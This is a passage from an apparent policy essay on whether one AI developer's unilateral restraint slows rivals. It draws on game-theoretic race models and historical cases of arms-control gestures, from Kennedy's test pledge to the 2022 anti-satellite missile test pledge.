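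They also describe a world they call Subversion, in which the front-runner pauses and the laggard races. The front-runner is likely to win anyway and fears a catastrophe, while the laggard sees a small chance to overtake and worries less about the danger. Pausing is the front-runner's best choice even though it expects the laggard to keep racing. A real leader would be in this position only if it thought its own racing added more danger than its rival's victory would. In the model, pausing becomes easier if victory brings a smaller advantage, or if neither state is sure that superintelligence can be built.

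### When careful leaders lose to careless followers

In patent races, the only cost of going faster is money. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which going faster also raises the risk of disaster. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety builds the first powerful AI, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its *enmity* if another team wins safely. Enmity measures how much the teams hate losing to one another.

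Suppose two teams know each other's skill, the leader is ahead by 0.3, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by choosing a level just below *s* − 0.3, and its expected payoff is then also about *s* − 0.3. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is half of *s*. The follower therefore prefers to lose as long as *s* is no more than 0.6, so the leader can choose 0.6 and still win, with a 40% chance of disaster. In general, the highest safety level the leader can choose and still win is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of only 0.1, that level would be 0.2, and the chance of disaster would be 80%.

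By the same arithmetic, a leader that commits itself to too much caution loses to the follower. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.7, the follower wins by choosing just under 0.4, and the chance of disaster rises from 40% to 60%. If the leader goes all the way to 1, the follower can win with nearly 0.7, and the chance falls to about 30%, because the follower has to give up less safety to win. This result depends on the follower choosing to be safer when it can win easily, which a company would do only if it took the danger seriously and faced no third competitor close behind.

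Armstrong and colleagues found that more teams and more enmity between them can each increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. To their surprise, information about rivals' progress also increases it, because teams that know they are close cut more corners. That would be a reason to worry about disclosures such as OpenAI's perplexity figures.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) were more hopeful in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. In their model, states that learn they are far apart compete less, while those that learn they are close drastically reduce safety to win. On balance, public information makes the race safer than private information does, unless even a small advantage in performance makes victory very likely. Armstrong and colleagues' model falls under this exception because it assumes that the team with the highest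 score always wins.

Overestimating a rival is also dangerous because it leads a state to put too much into capability. A developer that could show it was further behind than its rivals feared might calm them, but revealing a near-tie would alarm them. Which effect applies to AI depends largely on whether the market or recursive self-improvement would turn a lead of a few weeks into a decisive one.

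A rival's response depends on its hostility as well as its position in the race. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines when states use a new technology before they have learned how to make it safe. If the competitors are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard avoids the risky technology unless it catches up, which a long pause by the leader could allow. If the competitors are very hostile and the laggard is capable, the laggard may use the technology even while it is behind.

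Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, proposed a deal in which the leader keeps its lead, the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Where the rewards of being first are high, such a deal can prevent a race only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large. The leader must also have something it can share without helping the laggard build the technology it agreed not to pursue. That may be hard to find in AI, where the same methods serve many purposes.

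### What a broken pledge has to cost

In several models by The Anh Han and colleagues, developers can promise each other to act safely. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) describes the underlying race. In each round, two teams divide a market worth *b* in proportion to their speed. A safe team pays *c* for precautions, and an unsafe team works *s* times as fast.

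If *b* is 4, *c* is 1 and *s* is 1.5, two safe teams get 1 each and two unsafe teams get 2 each. When an unsafe team faces a safe one, the unsafe team gets 2.4 and the safe team gets 0.6. A team therefore earns more in each round by being unsafe, whatever the other does, though it also risks a disaster.

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), Han and colleagues let teams choose whether to make a binding agreement to act safely, and punished those that broke it. This led to good outcomes for society in every version of a short race they considered, whereas punishing everyone who took risks did not, because some risks were worth taking. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) explains that pledges work because the teams making them signal their intentions and accept punishment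 if they misbehave.

This would apply to frontier developers only if breaking their pledges carried serious penalties, and so far it doesn't. The models also rely on successful behaviour spreading through a population of players, but only a handful of companies train frontier AI systems, and each may get only one chance to learn from a mistake.

### How much one company's restraint achieves

Gan (2026) tried to quantify how rivals reply in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the model, three companies each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. One will win a commercial prize, and finishing earlier improves a company's odds. A catastrophe at any of them would destroy the value of all three. When they race, each spends 50%, and they reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field 18 months after AI can automate machine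 learning engineering, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way.

| Share spent by one restrained company | Share its two rivals choose | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three held back as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

The rivals slow down only slightly. If one of three companies almost stops, Gan's formulas imply that the other two take about 20 months instead of 18. The first company's chance of winning the prize falls from one in three to about one in eighty, and its restraint achieves 27% of the risk reduction that a rule binding all three would bring.

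The prize for winning explains most of this. A company under a common rule would accept another month of delay if it reduced the total hazard by 0.25 percentage points. A racing company would need a reduction of 8.3 points. Ignoring the danger that its speed adds for the other two companies accounts for 0.5 points of the difference, and the better odds of winning that it would give up account for 7.5.

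Gan also worked out how evenly matched rivals respond when one company restrains itself slightly. With *N* companies, the others slow down if the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what each company would keep without winning it, and speed up if it is worth less. That multiple is 0 for two companies, so the rival always slows down. It is 3 for three companies, 8 for four and 15 for five.

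When one company drops back, every other company's chance of winning improves. A company that had little chance before can now gain more from extra speed, while one that was already likely to win has less left to gain. In a crowded field, most companies start with little chance, so a small act of restraint by one company alone is more likely to backfire among five or six close competitors than between two.

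Gan's percentages illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts. The 75% is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose how strongly the prize rewards speed so that the companies would spend 50%. Each company also chooses one share for the whole period, so none can hold back for a while, watch what the others do and then change its share.

### Racing to catch up and then stopping

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two companies that can change speed at any time. In their model, safety research can handle AI systems up to some level of capability, and this level rises at a steady rate. If the more advanced company goes beyond it, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each company can race at full speed, stop completely, or *pace*, meaning advance only as fast as the safe level rises.

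Suppose safety advances at half of full speed. A company's profits grow at a rate of 2 for each unit of capability it adds and shrink at a rate of 1 for each unit its rival adds. If both race instead of pacing, each adds an extra half unit per unit of time, so their profits grow faster by 0.5. When the risk of disaster per unit of time is below 0.5, the extra growth outweighs the risk, and the companies can't sustain pacing. But a company that paces alone gives up growth of 1, because its own progress slows while its rival's doesn't. When the risk is between 0.5 and 1, each company therefore paces if it expects the other to pace and races otherwise. When the risk is above 1, a company would slow down at times even against a rival that always raced.

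Fudenberg and Koh give an example from the middle range, in which one company is slightly ahead and exactly level with safety. The leader slows to the pace of safety, and the follower races until it catches up. In one equilibrium, the follower then slows down too, and both remain safe for good. In the other, the follower keeps racing and the leader has wasted its lead. Expecting this, the leader would rather race from the start, though the failed attempt at restraint would cost it only about 1.5% of its expected profits here.

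In both cases, the follower runs at full speed while it is behind. A leader that pauses and sees its rival still racing a month later therefore can't tell whether its restraint has failed. The rival's behavior once it draws level is a better test, but by then the leader has given up its advantage. The model also gives a reason to slow down early. If AI systems are already far beyond what safety research can handle, the leader races on, because waiting for safety to catch up would sacrifice too much growth and leave it exposed to disaster in the meantime.

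These results hold only if companies would lose enough from a disaster to care about it and can see what their rivals are doing. A company that could hide its progress for six months could race in secret and end up ahead by three months of full-speed progress. At moderate levels of risk, companies keep pacing themselves only if rivals would discover secret racing soon enough. Embedded evaluators could shorten the delay by reporting on models before release, if the companies let them publish what a rival would need to know.

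## Arms-race restraint that was answered in kind

A developer that pauses for months may learn what its rival wants only after losing its lead. The American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a less risky way to find out in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), when the United States and the Soviet Union were expanding their nuclear arsenals. One side would take a small conciliatory step without waiting for negotiations and invite the other to reciprocate. If the other side did, the first would take a larger step. Osgood described this as an arms race in reverse and named it *graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction*, or GRIT.

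### Osgood's rules and the laboratory

Osgood set out detailed rules for the side that begins:

- It announces each step in advance as part of a deliberate policy, and invites a reply.
- It carries out the step on schedule, whether or not the rival has promised anything.
- It chooses steps that the rival will see as reducing a threat, and that the rival can check.
- It starts small and takes larger risks only as the rival reciprocates.
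- It continues for a considerable time even without a reply.
- It varies the steps, so that it doesn't weaken itself too much in any one area.
- It keeps enough weapons to retaliate. If the rival takes advantage, it responds firmly, but only enough to restore the earlier position.

These rules protect the side that begins, but they also weaken its signal. In Kydd's model, the early steps reveal little, because an opportunist could take them without giving up much. Osgood expected the steps to add up, because a government used to seeing bad faith would find a long and varied series harder to explain away than a single gesture.

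Psychologists tested parts of the plan in repeated prisoner's dilemma games, usually by having people play an opponent whose moves the experimenter had programmed. Svenn Lindskold's 1978 review of this work, *Trust Development, the GRIT Proposal, and the Effects of Conciliatory Acts on Conflict and Cooperation*, found that it broadly supported Osgood. People cooperated more with an opponent who announced cooperative moves and then made them, and repeated conciliatory acts built trust.

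Lindskold and Collins (1978), in *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals*, tested several of the rules together. They had 32 groups and 32 individuals each play 30 rounds against one of four programmed strategies. The GRIT opponent stated its general intentions, announced each choice and sometimes retaliated when a player exploited it. Another made deceptive announcements. A third played *tit for tat*, copying the player's previous move, and sent no messages. GRIT drew the most cooperation from both groups and individuals, although only about eight groups and eight individuals can have faced each strategy.

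Retaliation seems to matter too. In another experiment of the period, players whose attacks had drawn equal retaliation responded better when the same opponent later promised to cooperate. The effect soon faded, probably because the opponent no longer punished players who took advantage of its promises.

In a thirty-round game, a conciliatory player has time to recover from an early loss, but a developer with a three-month lead may not. A government must also deal with allies and voters, whom these experiments left out.

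### Kennedy's halt to atmospheric tests

Kennedy (1963) made the best-known offer of this kind on 10 June 1963. In *American University Commencement*, he said the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. He also promised, "We will not be the first to resume" (quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations). The pledge was conditional, but it took effect at once and needed nobody's signature.

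Kennedy gave up little that year, because neither country was testing in the atmosphere when he spoke and both could continue testing underground. The United States had finished its latest atmospheric series in November 1962 and the Soviet Union in December. But he gave up an option he had valued. When he decided in March 1962 to resume atmospheric testing, after a Soviet series the previous autumn, he gave reasons that The Harvard Crimson described as almost purely military. He also took a political risk, and one Ohio newspaper called the speech an "appeasement cue". Other governments could check his promise without inspectors because an explosion in the atmosphere spreads radioactive debris across borders.

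The Soviet press printed the speech in full. On 20 June the two governments agreed to set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow, and on 2 July the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed banning all nuclear tests except those underground. Eight weeks after the speech, on 5 August, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. In the following months, according to Russia Matters, both superpowers announced cuts in military spending and in the production of uranium and plutonium for bombs, and modest troop withdrawals from the front lines in Central Europe. They did not negotiate any of these in detail.

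The sociologist Amitai Etzioni treated this period as a test of GRIT in *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967). He argued that the Soviet government had answered American gestures in kind, and that these gestures improved relations even though they had little strategic importance. By autumn the exchange was stalling, partly because its speed had alarmed America's allies and some of the American public. According to an article from Harvard's Belfer Center, Etzioni missed that these steps continued under President Johnson after Kennedy's death that November, so the thaw lasted longer than his study suggests.

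Other causes were at work before the speech. American presidents had wanted a test ban since 1958, according to the Hoover Institution. Khrushchev had also agreed to negotiate before he heard the promise to stop testing. Kennedy announced in the same speech that Khrushchev and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had agreed to hold talks, according to the JFK Library, and Time reported that these would begin in Moscow in July. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both governments, and Khrushchev was quarrelling openly with China, which opposed the treaty.

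The speech may have influenced the kind of treaty Khrushchev would accept. The Soviet Union had rejected a ban that exempted underground tests in 1962, but he proposed one himself the next summer. His quarrel with China could also explain the change.

The treaty was also easy to keep. Negotiators had argued for years about how many inspections would be needed to catch hidden underground tests, and they ended the dispute by leaving those tests out. Each superpower exploded more nuclear devices after the treaty than before it. A critic in The New York Review of Books called disarmament negotiations "a theater of delusion" and the treaty their outstanding example. That seems too harsh, since the treaty ended most of the fallout, but the arms race did continue underground. A developer that had just finished a large training run could make a similarly easy promise by offering not to start another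 until a rival did.

### The nuclear withdrawals of 1991

The largest exchange of unilateral cuts came nearly thirty years later and concerned tactical nuclear weapons, short-range arms meant for use on or near a battlefield. President George H. W. Bush announced the first American cuts on 27 September 1991. According to the U.S. State Department (2020), he said the United States would make them whatever the Soviet Union did, but invited the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, to "go down this road with us". Gorbachev replied with similar cuts on 5 October. After the Soviet Union collapsed in December, Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, confirmed Gorbachev's promises and added to them on 29 January 1992, the day after Bush announced a second round.

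These promises are called the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives. The table is based on the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance*.

| | United States | Soviet Union, then Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical weapons in 1991 | Nearly 5,000 deployed overseas | Between 12,000 and nearly 21,700 in total |
| Weapons for ground forces | Destroy all artillery shells and short-range missile warheads | Destroy all artillery shells, tactical missile warheads and mines |
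| Weapons at sea | Remove them from surface ships and attack submarines in normal times | Remove them, and destroy a third |
| Weapons for aircraft | Remove them from land-based naval aircraft, but keep bombs in Europe | Destroy half |
| Completion | Withdrawals in 1992, destruction in 2003 | Withdrawals from Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine in 1992; little evidence released on destruction |

The total American nuclear stockpile fell from 21,392 weapons in 1990 to 10,979 at the end of 1994. Koch (2018), in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, writes that the United States never cut so many weapons so quickly in any other period. She calls the method "unilateral-reciprocal" because Bush acted alone but challenged Gorbachev to follow.

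Bush gave up many weapons that American commanders did not want to keep. The Nuclear Threat Initiative reports that a study by the military's Joint Staff had found nuclear artillery shells expensive, prone to trouble and largely obsolete because conventional weapons had become more accurate. Policy officials at the Pentagon still strongly opposed giving the shells up, but scrapping largely obsolete weapons is a fairly weak signal of good intentions. Bush acted mainly because he feared that an unstable Soviet Union might lose control of its weapons, after hardliners had attempted a coup against Gorbachev in August. If Gorbachev moved those weapons to safer places, Bush would benefit whatever Gorbachev thought of him.

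Gorbachev had his own reasons to accept quickly. The National Security Archive (2016), a research centre that publishes declassified documents, notes that Bush had taken up proposals Gorbachev made years earlier. This makes it hard to say who went first. A CIA assessment, summarised by World History Commons, suggested that Gorbachev replied so quickly and broadly to show the Americans he was still a leader after the coup.

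Gorbachev's reply went further than Bush had asked in some respects, but it also overstated some cuts. The papers of his adviser Chernyaev record a one-year halt to nuclear tests and a plan to cut the armed forces by 700,000 people. Gorbachev also took 503 long-range missiles off alert, but the CIA noticed that his figures included missiles already out of service, according to *Gorbachev's Response to the US Nuclear Initiative*, a paper published by The Black Vault. A rival that wants to look cooperative can easily count cuts it has already made.

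Neither side had the right to inspect the other. The promises came from speeches, so nobody had defined which weapons they covered or what counted as eliminating one. An excerpt from the Center for History and New Media shows that the CIA calculated the Soviet Union would destroy almost 75 per cent of its tactical warheads if Gorbachev kept his word, but doubted that he could. In 2018 Russia's foreign ministry claimed a reduction of 75 per cent and said the remaining weapons were in central storage. In 2020 the State Department thought that Russia had probably made the cuts it declared, but had broken its promise to eliminate all warheads for its ground forces. Russia had fielded the Iskander, a short-range missile that can carry a nuclear warhead. As early as 2005, a Russian general had told American officials that he could not say Russia would keep every promise.

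Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* that Russia has about 1,794 tactical nuclear weapons left, though without much confidence. That would be 85 to 92 per cent below the estimates for 1991. They also report that a nuclear storage site in Belarus appears nearly complete, 34 years after the last Soviet tactical weapons left that country. Russia thus seems to have kept most of its promises for decades without inspection, but to have abandoned the part that came to conflict with its military plans. Some of the decline would have happened anyway, because warheads age and Russia could not afford to replace them all in the 1990s.

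### Gorbachev's test moratorium and his troop cuts

The United States had not reciprocated Gorbachev's own first moves. On 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, he stopped all Soviet nuclear tests, including those underground, and invited the United States to stop too. He extended the moratorium several times. In July 1986 he allowed scientists from an American environmental group to set up seismometers near the main Soviet test site to help confirm that no tests were taking place there. The United States carried out more than 20 tests during the moratorium. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 26 February 1987, after nearly 19 months.

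The moratorium followed Osgood's rules closely. Gorbachev announced it, invited the United States to reciprocate, continued it when the United States did not, and made it easier to verify. President Reagan's officials were unpersuaded, arguing that the Soviet Union had just completed a series of tests and could wait, while the United States still needed tests to develop new weapons. Their objection had some merit, because a hostile Soviet government might also have paused in the hope of halting the American programme. It could have resumed testing at any time, so it would have risked little.

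In *U.N. Address*, delivered on 7 December 1988, Gorbachev (1988) promised to cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 troops within two years, without waiting for talks, and to withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary by 1991. The Los Angeles Times editorial *Gorbachev Finally Serves Up the Beef in Perestroika* put the cut at about a tenth of the Soviet military and called it the evidence the West had been asking for. Gorbachev had already said that Soviet forces should be organised for defence, and the withdrawal would remove some of the tanks that made an attack possible.

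A government planning to invade Western Europe would have needed those tanks far more than another year of nuclear tests, while a defensive one could spare them because Soviet conventional forces in Europe would still be larger than NATO's. Western intelligence could also track the tanks as they left, as American analysts did in the *National Intelligence Council Memorandum, Status of Soviet Unilateral Withdrawals* (World History Commons).

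Sceptics explained the cuts differently. The Los Angeles Times opinion article *Pursuing Breathing Space With Unilateral Arms Cuts* argued that Gorbachev wanted to deprive the West of its enemy, and with it the will to arm. The Soviet economy was also weak and soldiers are expensive, so even a hostile leader might have welcomed cuts that saved money. Yet whatever his motives, fewer tanks faced NATO, and the Soviet Union could not have brought them back quickly or secretly. This gave the troop cuts an advantage over the test moratorium, which lost all its value to the West once testing resumed.

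Western governments were still slow to respond. Declassified files described by the National Security Archive show that the speech surprised American officials and that Bush, then president-elect, asked for time to review the issues. The archive's researchers believe he lost at least a year of possible arms reductions. NATO said it would seek bigger cuts in negotiations, according to The Press' *Soviets to cut Armed Forces by 500,000 men* (1988). According to the National Security Archive (2018), senior Italian officials complained to an American envoy that defence spending would be harder to maintain as the public became less afraid of the Soviet Union.

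In May 1989 Bush proposed equal ceilings on American and Soviet troops stationed in Europe, and in November 1990 the two alliances signed a treaty limiting their tanks, artillery and aircraft. By then most of the communist governments in Eastern Europe had fallen, so Bush's proposal was hardly the only reason for the treaty.

Western leaders also knew more about Gorbachev by the time of the second signal. In 1985 he was almost unknown, and they ignored him. By December 1988 he had signed a treaty eliminating a whole class of missiles and had begun to withdraw from Afghanistan. Cutting tanks was probably better evidence than a test moratorium, but it might not have convinced many people in 1985 either.

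### The pause in recombinant DNA research

Scientists have also restrained themselves while competing with one another. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria, a technique called *recombinant DNA*. Some feared they might create a dangerous microbe and let it escape. In April 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg met a small group of colleagues at MIT, and on 26 July they published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to defer certain experiments. Time's *Doomsday* describes these as experiments that used animal tumour viruses or would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs.

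Many scientists protested, but "the voluntary moratorium … was universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. It lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in June 1976.

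The scientists who gave up the most were among those who asked for the pause. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the basic method of cloning genes, signed the letter, so other laboratories could see that the leaders were not using the pause to get further ahead. But the sacrifice was limited, because the letter named only a few kinds of experiment and the signatories expected a conference to settle the matter within months.

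No one inspected the laboratories, but few groups yet had the skill to do the work, they knew one another, and a scientist who broke the pause could not publish the result without revealing the violation. The letter also asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee and draft guidelines, according to the encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference*. Since the NIH funded much of American biology, a researcher who ignored the pause risked losing funding as well as facing disapproval. AI developers, by contrast, can use what they learn without publishing it, and they do not depend on a common funder.

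Commercial interest in gene cloning had already begun during the pause. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes how an early cloning experiment raised safety fears but also encouraged entrepreneurs. Stanford University applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, while the pause was in effect. But the industry hardly existed yet, so nobody lost a product or a market by waiting. Researchers were less disciplined once the rewards were closer. In 1977, researchers in San Francisco competing to clone the insulin gene used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified.

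Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) recalls that Berg did not want to say whether he regretted raising the alarm, which had led to public outcry and threats of regulation as well as the pause. A company's managers might take this as a warning that publicly admitting danger can bring unwanted rules.

### Restraint and the thaw around it

When rivals reciprocated restraint, they already wanted much the same outcome. Khrushchev had agreed to talks, Gorbachev had been proposing nuclear cuts for years, and biologists feared an accident in their own laboratories. These cases were close to an assurance game, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does, so the first mover mainly had to show that it was time to act. It seldom risked falling behind, because it gave up only further tests after finishing a series, shells its generals disliked, or a few experiments for a few months.

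This makes the cases weaker evidence for going first than they appear. A thaw can make leaders willing to restrain themselves and their rivals willing to reply, so the two acts can come close together even if the first did not cause the second. Gorbachev's reply in 1991 was quick and matched some of the American measures category by category, which shows that he was answering Bush. It doesn't show how many of those weapons he would have withdrawn that winter anyway, with his country falling apart. Choosing cases because they ended well also leaves out gestures that led nowhere or were followed by a build-up, as when the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after President Nixon renounced such weapons in 1969.

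In *Three-Way Street* (1990), Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman studied long records of cooperative and hostile acts among the United States, the Soviet Union and China. They tested whether one country's cooperation predicted another's, after allowing for how the second was already behaving, and found that the superpowers tended to answer each other in kind. This is better evidence than a handful of famous speeches, although a change that affected both governments at once, such as a crisis that frightened both, could produce the same pattern.

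Gorbachev's test moratorium began at a tenser time than the other signals described here, with Soviet troops still fighting in Afghanistan and before he had met Reagan. It lasted longer than Kennedy's eight-week wait or the biologists' seven-month pause, but the United States never joined it.

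## Arms-race restraint that was ignored or exploited

Reagan's officials doubted that Gorbachev was giving anything up when he halted nuclear tests, and they wanted to test new weapons whatever he did. Other governments have believed a rival was holding back and used the rival's pause to get ahead.

Restraint can therefore fail because the rival doesn't believe it, doesn't care about it or tries to exploit it. The rival keeps arming in all three cases, so they look alike from outside. Historians can sometimes tell them apart by finding out what the rival had already planned and what its officials told one another.

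| Restraint | What the first side gave up | Could the rival check? | What the rival did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1906–07 | Two of eight planned battleships | Yes | Germany went from three large warships a year to four |
| United States, Britain and Soviet Union, 1958–61 | All nuclear tests | Yes in the atmosphere, but not always underground | The Soviet Union resumed first, with a large series |
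| United States, 1969 | All biological weapons | Only in part | The Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme |
| United States, 1977–78 | A new bomber and, for a time, the neutron bomb | Yes | The Soviet Union went on arming, but promised not to build neutron bombs first |
| United States, 2022 | Missile tests that destroy satellites | Yes | Russia, China and India made no such promise |

### British battleships and the German law of 1908

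In 1906 Britain had just launched the *Dreadnought*, a battleship faster and with more heavy guns than any before it. The previous government had planned four more ships of this type a year, but in July a new Liberal government told Parliament it would start only three that year. According to Hansard's *Navy Estimates, 1906-7* (1906), it also dropped three destroyers and four submarines, and the cuts reduced the eventual bill from £9.3 million to £6.8 million. The following year it would start two large ships, adding a third only if the coming Hague peace conference failed to agree on arms reductions. The minister, Edmund Robertson, said this would show Britain's "good faith".

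Other governments could easily check the cuts, because Parliament voted the money in public and a battleship took about two years to build, but they had more reason to doubt that Britain was sacrificing much. Robertson assured members that the navy's strength was "overwhelming" and that foreign navies had progressed less than expected. His opponent Arthur Lee warned that influential people abroad suspected Britain, with its worldwide empire, of trying to restrict its rivals' growth. Lee also noted that the war secretary had promised to lead the way in disarmament while preparing a larger force than ever for service overseas.

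Germany refused to discuss disarmament at The Hague. In May 1907 a member of Parliament asked whether Britain would now build the third ship (Hansard, 1907), and Britain built it. In 1908 Germany passed a law to replace its large warships after 20 years instead of 25. The law, which Steinberg (1971) quotes in full in *The Novelle of 1908*, raised the rate of building to four large ships a year until 1911.

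Germany had probably decided to expand its navy before Britain made its cuts. In March 1906, a member of Parliament asked about Germany's decision "largely to increase her Navy". The prime minister, Henry Campbell-Bannerman, replied that he assumed the increase depended on what Germany thought its empire and commerce needed (Hansard, 1906). Steinberg also cites papers on the navy's development that reached Alfred von Tirpitz, the German navy minister, in early June, several weeks before the British announcement. Elections in early 1907 produced a German parliament more willing to pay for Tirpitz's ships.

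The *Dreadnought* created the opening that Germany saw. Sandhaus explains in *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910* that the new design made all earlier battleships obsolete and so wiped out Britain's existing advantage. Britain had started a new race in which it was only a few ships ahead. Giving up two of those ships may have made catching up look a little easier, but there is no sign that it was decisive. Britain ordered eight large ships in 1909, after intelligence suggested that Germany was secretly ordering ships and collecting materials in advance.

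### Carter's bomber and neutron bomb

President Jimmy Carter cancelled production of the B-1, a supersonic bomber, in June 1977. The air force had wanted 244 of them. Carter asked the Soviet Union for nothing in return, and he decided to arm older bombers with long-range cruise missiles, which he thought would get past Soviet air defences more cheaply. The threat to the Soviet Union therefore changed but did not necessarily shrink. The Soviets continued work on a similar bomber, the Tu-160, which first flew in 1981.

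In April 1978 Carter postponed production of the neutron bomb, a small nuclear weapon that would kill tank crews with radiation while causing less blast damage than an ordinary one. This time he asked for something in return. He said his final decision would depend on Soviet restraint in weapons and deployments, but he didn't say how much restraint would be enough. Later that month the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, promised not to produce neutron bombs unless the United States did. He gave up little by promising this, because the weapon was meant to stop Soviet tanks and his government had campaigned against it. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union kept deploying new SS-20 missiles that could reach Western Europe. Carter also annoyed the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, who had taken a political risk by supporting the weapon.

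Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, concluded in 1979 that the Soviet Union kept building weapons whether the United States built or cut. The spending figures support this better for the years of American cuts than for the years of American growth. American military spending fell by roughly a third, after inflation, between 1968 and 1976, while the CIA estimated that Soviet spending grew by 4 to 5 per cent a year over most of that period. American spending then began to rise. In 1983, four years after Brown's statement, the CIA concluded that Soviet spending growth had slowed from 1976 to about 2 per cent a year, with hardly any growth in purchases of new weapons.

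Two periods are too few to establish that the Soviet Union was treating the arms race as a game of chicken, speeding up when its rival slowed down and slowing down when its rival sped up. The changes in spending also have simpler explanations. American spending fell mainly because the Vietnam War was ending, and the Soviet economy was running into trouble by the late 1970s. The estimates are also rough, since the CIA had to work out Soviet spending from the weapons it could observe. Brown was probably right that American cuts did little to slow the Soviet Union, but the later figures don't show it matching American increases either.

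Soviet leaders had little reason to think the United States was holding back overall. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Secretary of Defense Harold Brown* (2017), Pentagon historians argue that the Carter administration laid the foundation for Reagan's military build-up. A developer that cancels one model while enlarging its data centres could expect the same lack of response from its rivals.

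### The pledge not to destroy satellites

In April 2022 the United States became the first country to promise not to carry out destructive tests of missiles that fly straight up from Earth to hit satellites, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2022). Russia had destroyed a satellite this way five months earlier, leaving more than 1,800 pieces of debris large enough to track. The Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium* (2025) reports that a Chinese test in 2007 left more than 3,500 pieces, over 2,500 of which were still in orbit 18 years later. The debris makes the promise easy to check. The State Department said many parties could verify compliance and identify a violator, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022).

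By January 2025, 37 other countries had joined the United States in promising not to test missiles that destroy satellites. In December 2022, 155 countries had voted for a United Nations resolution calling on all countries to make that promise. China and Russia were among the nine that voted against it, and India was among the nine that abstained, SpaceNews (2023) reported. China, Russia and India are the only countries besides the United States that have destroyed satellites with such missiles, so every country that followed the American example promised not to do something it had never done. Promises by dozens of small AI companies not to train frontier models could similarly fail to slow the race at all.

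Russia and China could believe the US pledge not to conduct destructive anti-satellite missile tests, but it gave them little reason to respond. The pledge covers only tests, so the United States may still develop the missiles and use them in a war. The Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* notes that today's interceptors cannot reach most early-warning satellites, many of which orbit at nearly 36,000 kilometres. The United States also depends heavily on satellites, and the Secure World Foundation expects it to suffer more than its adversaries if destructive tests become normal. Russia and China have long preferred a treaty against placing weapons in space, which the United States has rejected.

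It is too early to say whether the pledge has prevented any tests. Countries carried out 16 destructive tests between 1968 and 2022, about one every three and a half years, so a few years without one are weak evidence. In 2025 the Secure World Foundation was still urging the American government to keep the pledge. The pledge remains a statement of policy that a president can withdraw without anyone else's consent, so whether it stands in 2026 depends on an administration that did not make it.

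### The test moratorium that ended in 1961

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain conducted 231 nuclear tests between 1953 and 1958, according to the National Security Archive. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing. It had just finished a large series, while the United States and Britain were about to begin theirs. They went ahead with their tests, and the Soviet Union resumed its own that autumn. All three countries stopped in early November, as talks on a permanent ban began in Geneva.

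The United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons without a treaty or inspectors. Fallout would reveal an explosion in the atmosphere, but a small underground one could be mistaken for an earthquake. The Soviet Union resisted inspections on its territory, partly because spies might discover that it had exaggerated its arsenal, according to Bowdoin College's *Beneath the Surface* (2023). From the start, weapons laboratories pressed to resume testing, according to Project Syndicate's *Nuclear Lessons Unlearned* (2011). At the end of 1959, President Eisenhower declared the United States free to test again, though he promised to give notice first.

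Khrushchev vowed for months that the Soviet Union would not be the first to resume nuclear testing, according to Time's *Nikita Khrushchev* (1961). On 31 August 1961 his government announced that it would test again, and it did so the next day. In October it set off explosions of about 30 and 50 megatons, according to an American chronology in an archive kept by the human rights group ICAAD. The second remains the largest nuclear explosion ever. The United States conducted a small underground test on 15 September, but did not test in the atmosphere until April 1962, nearly eight months after the Soviet Union had resumed testing.

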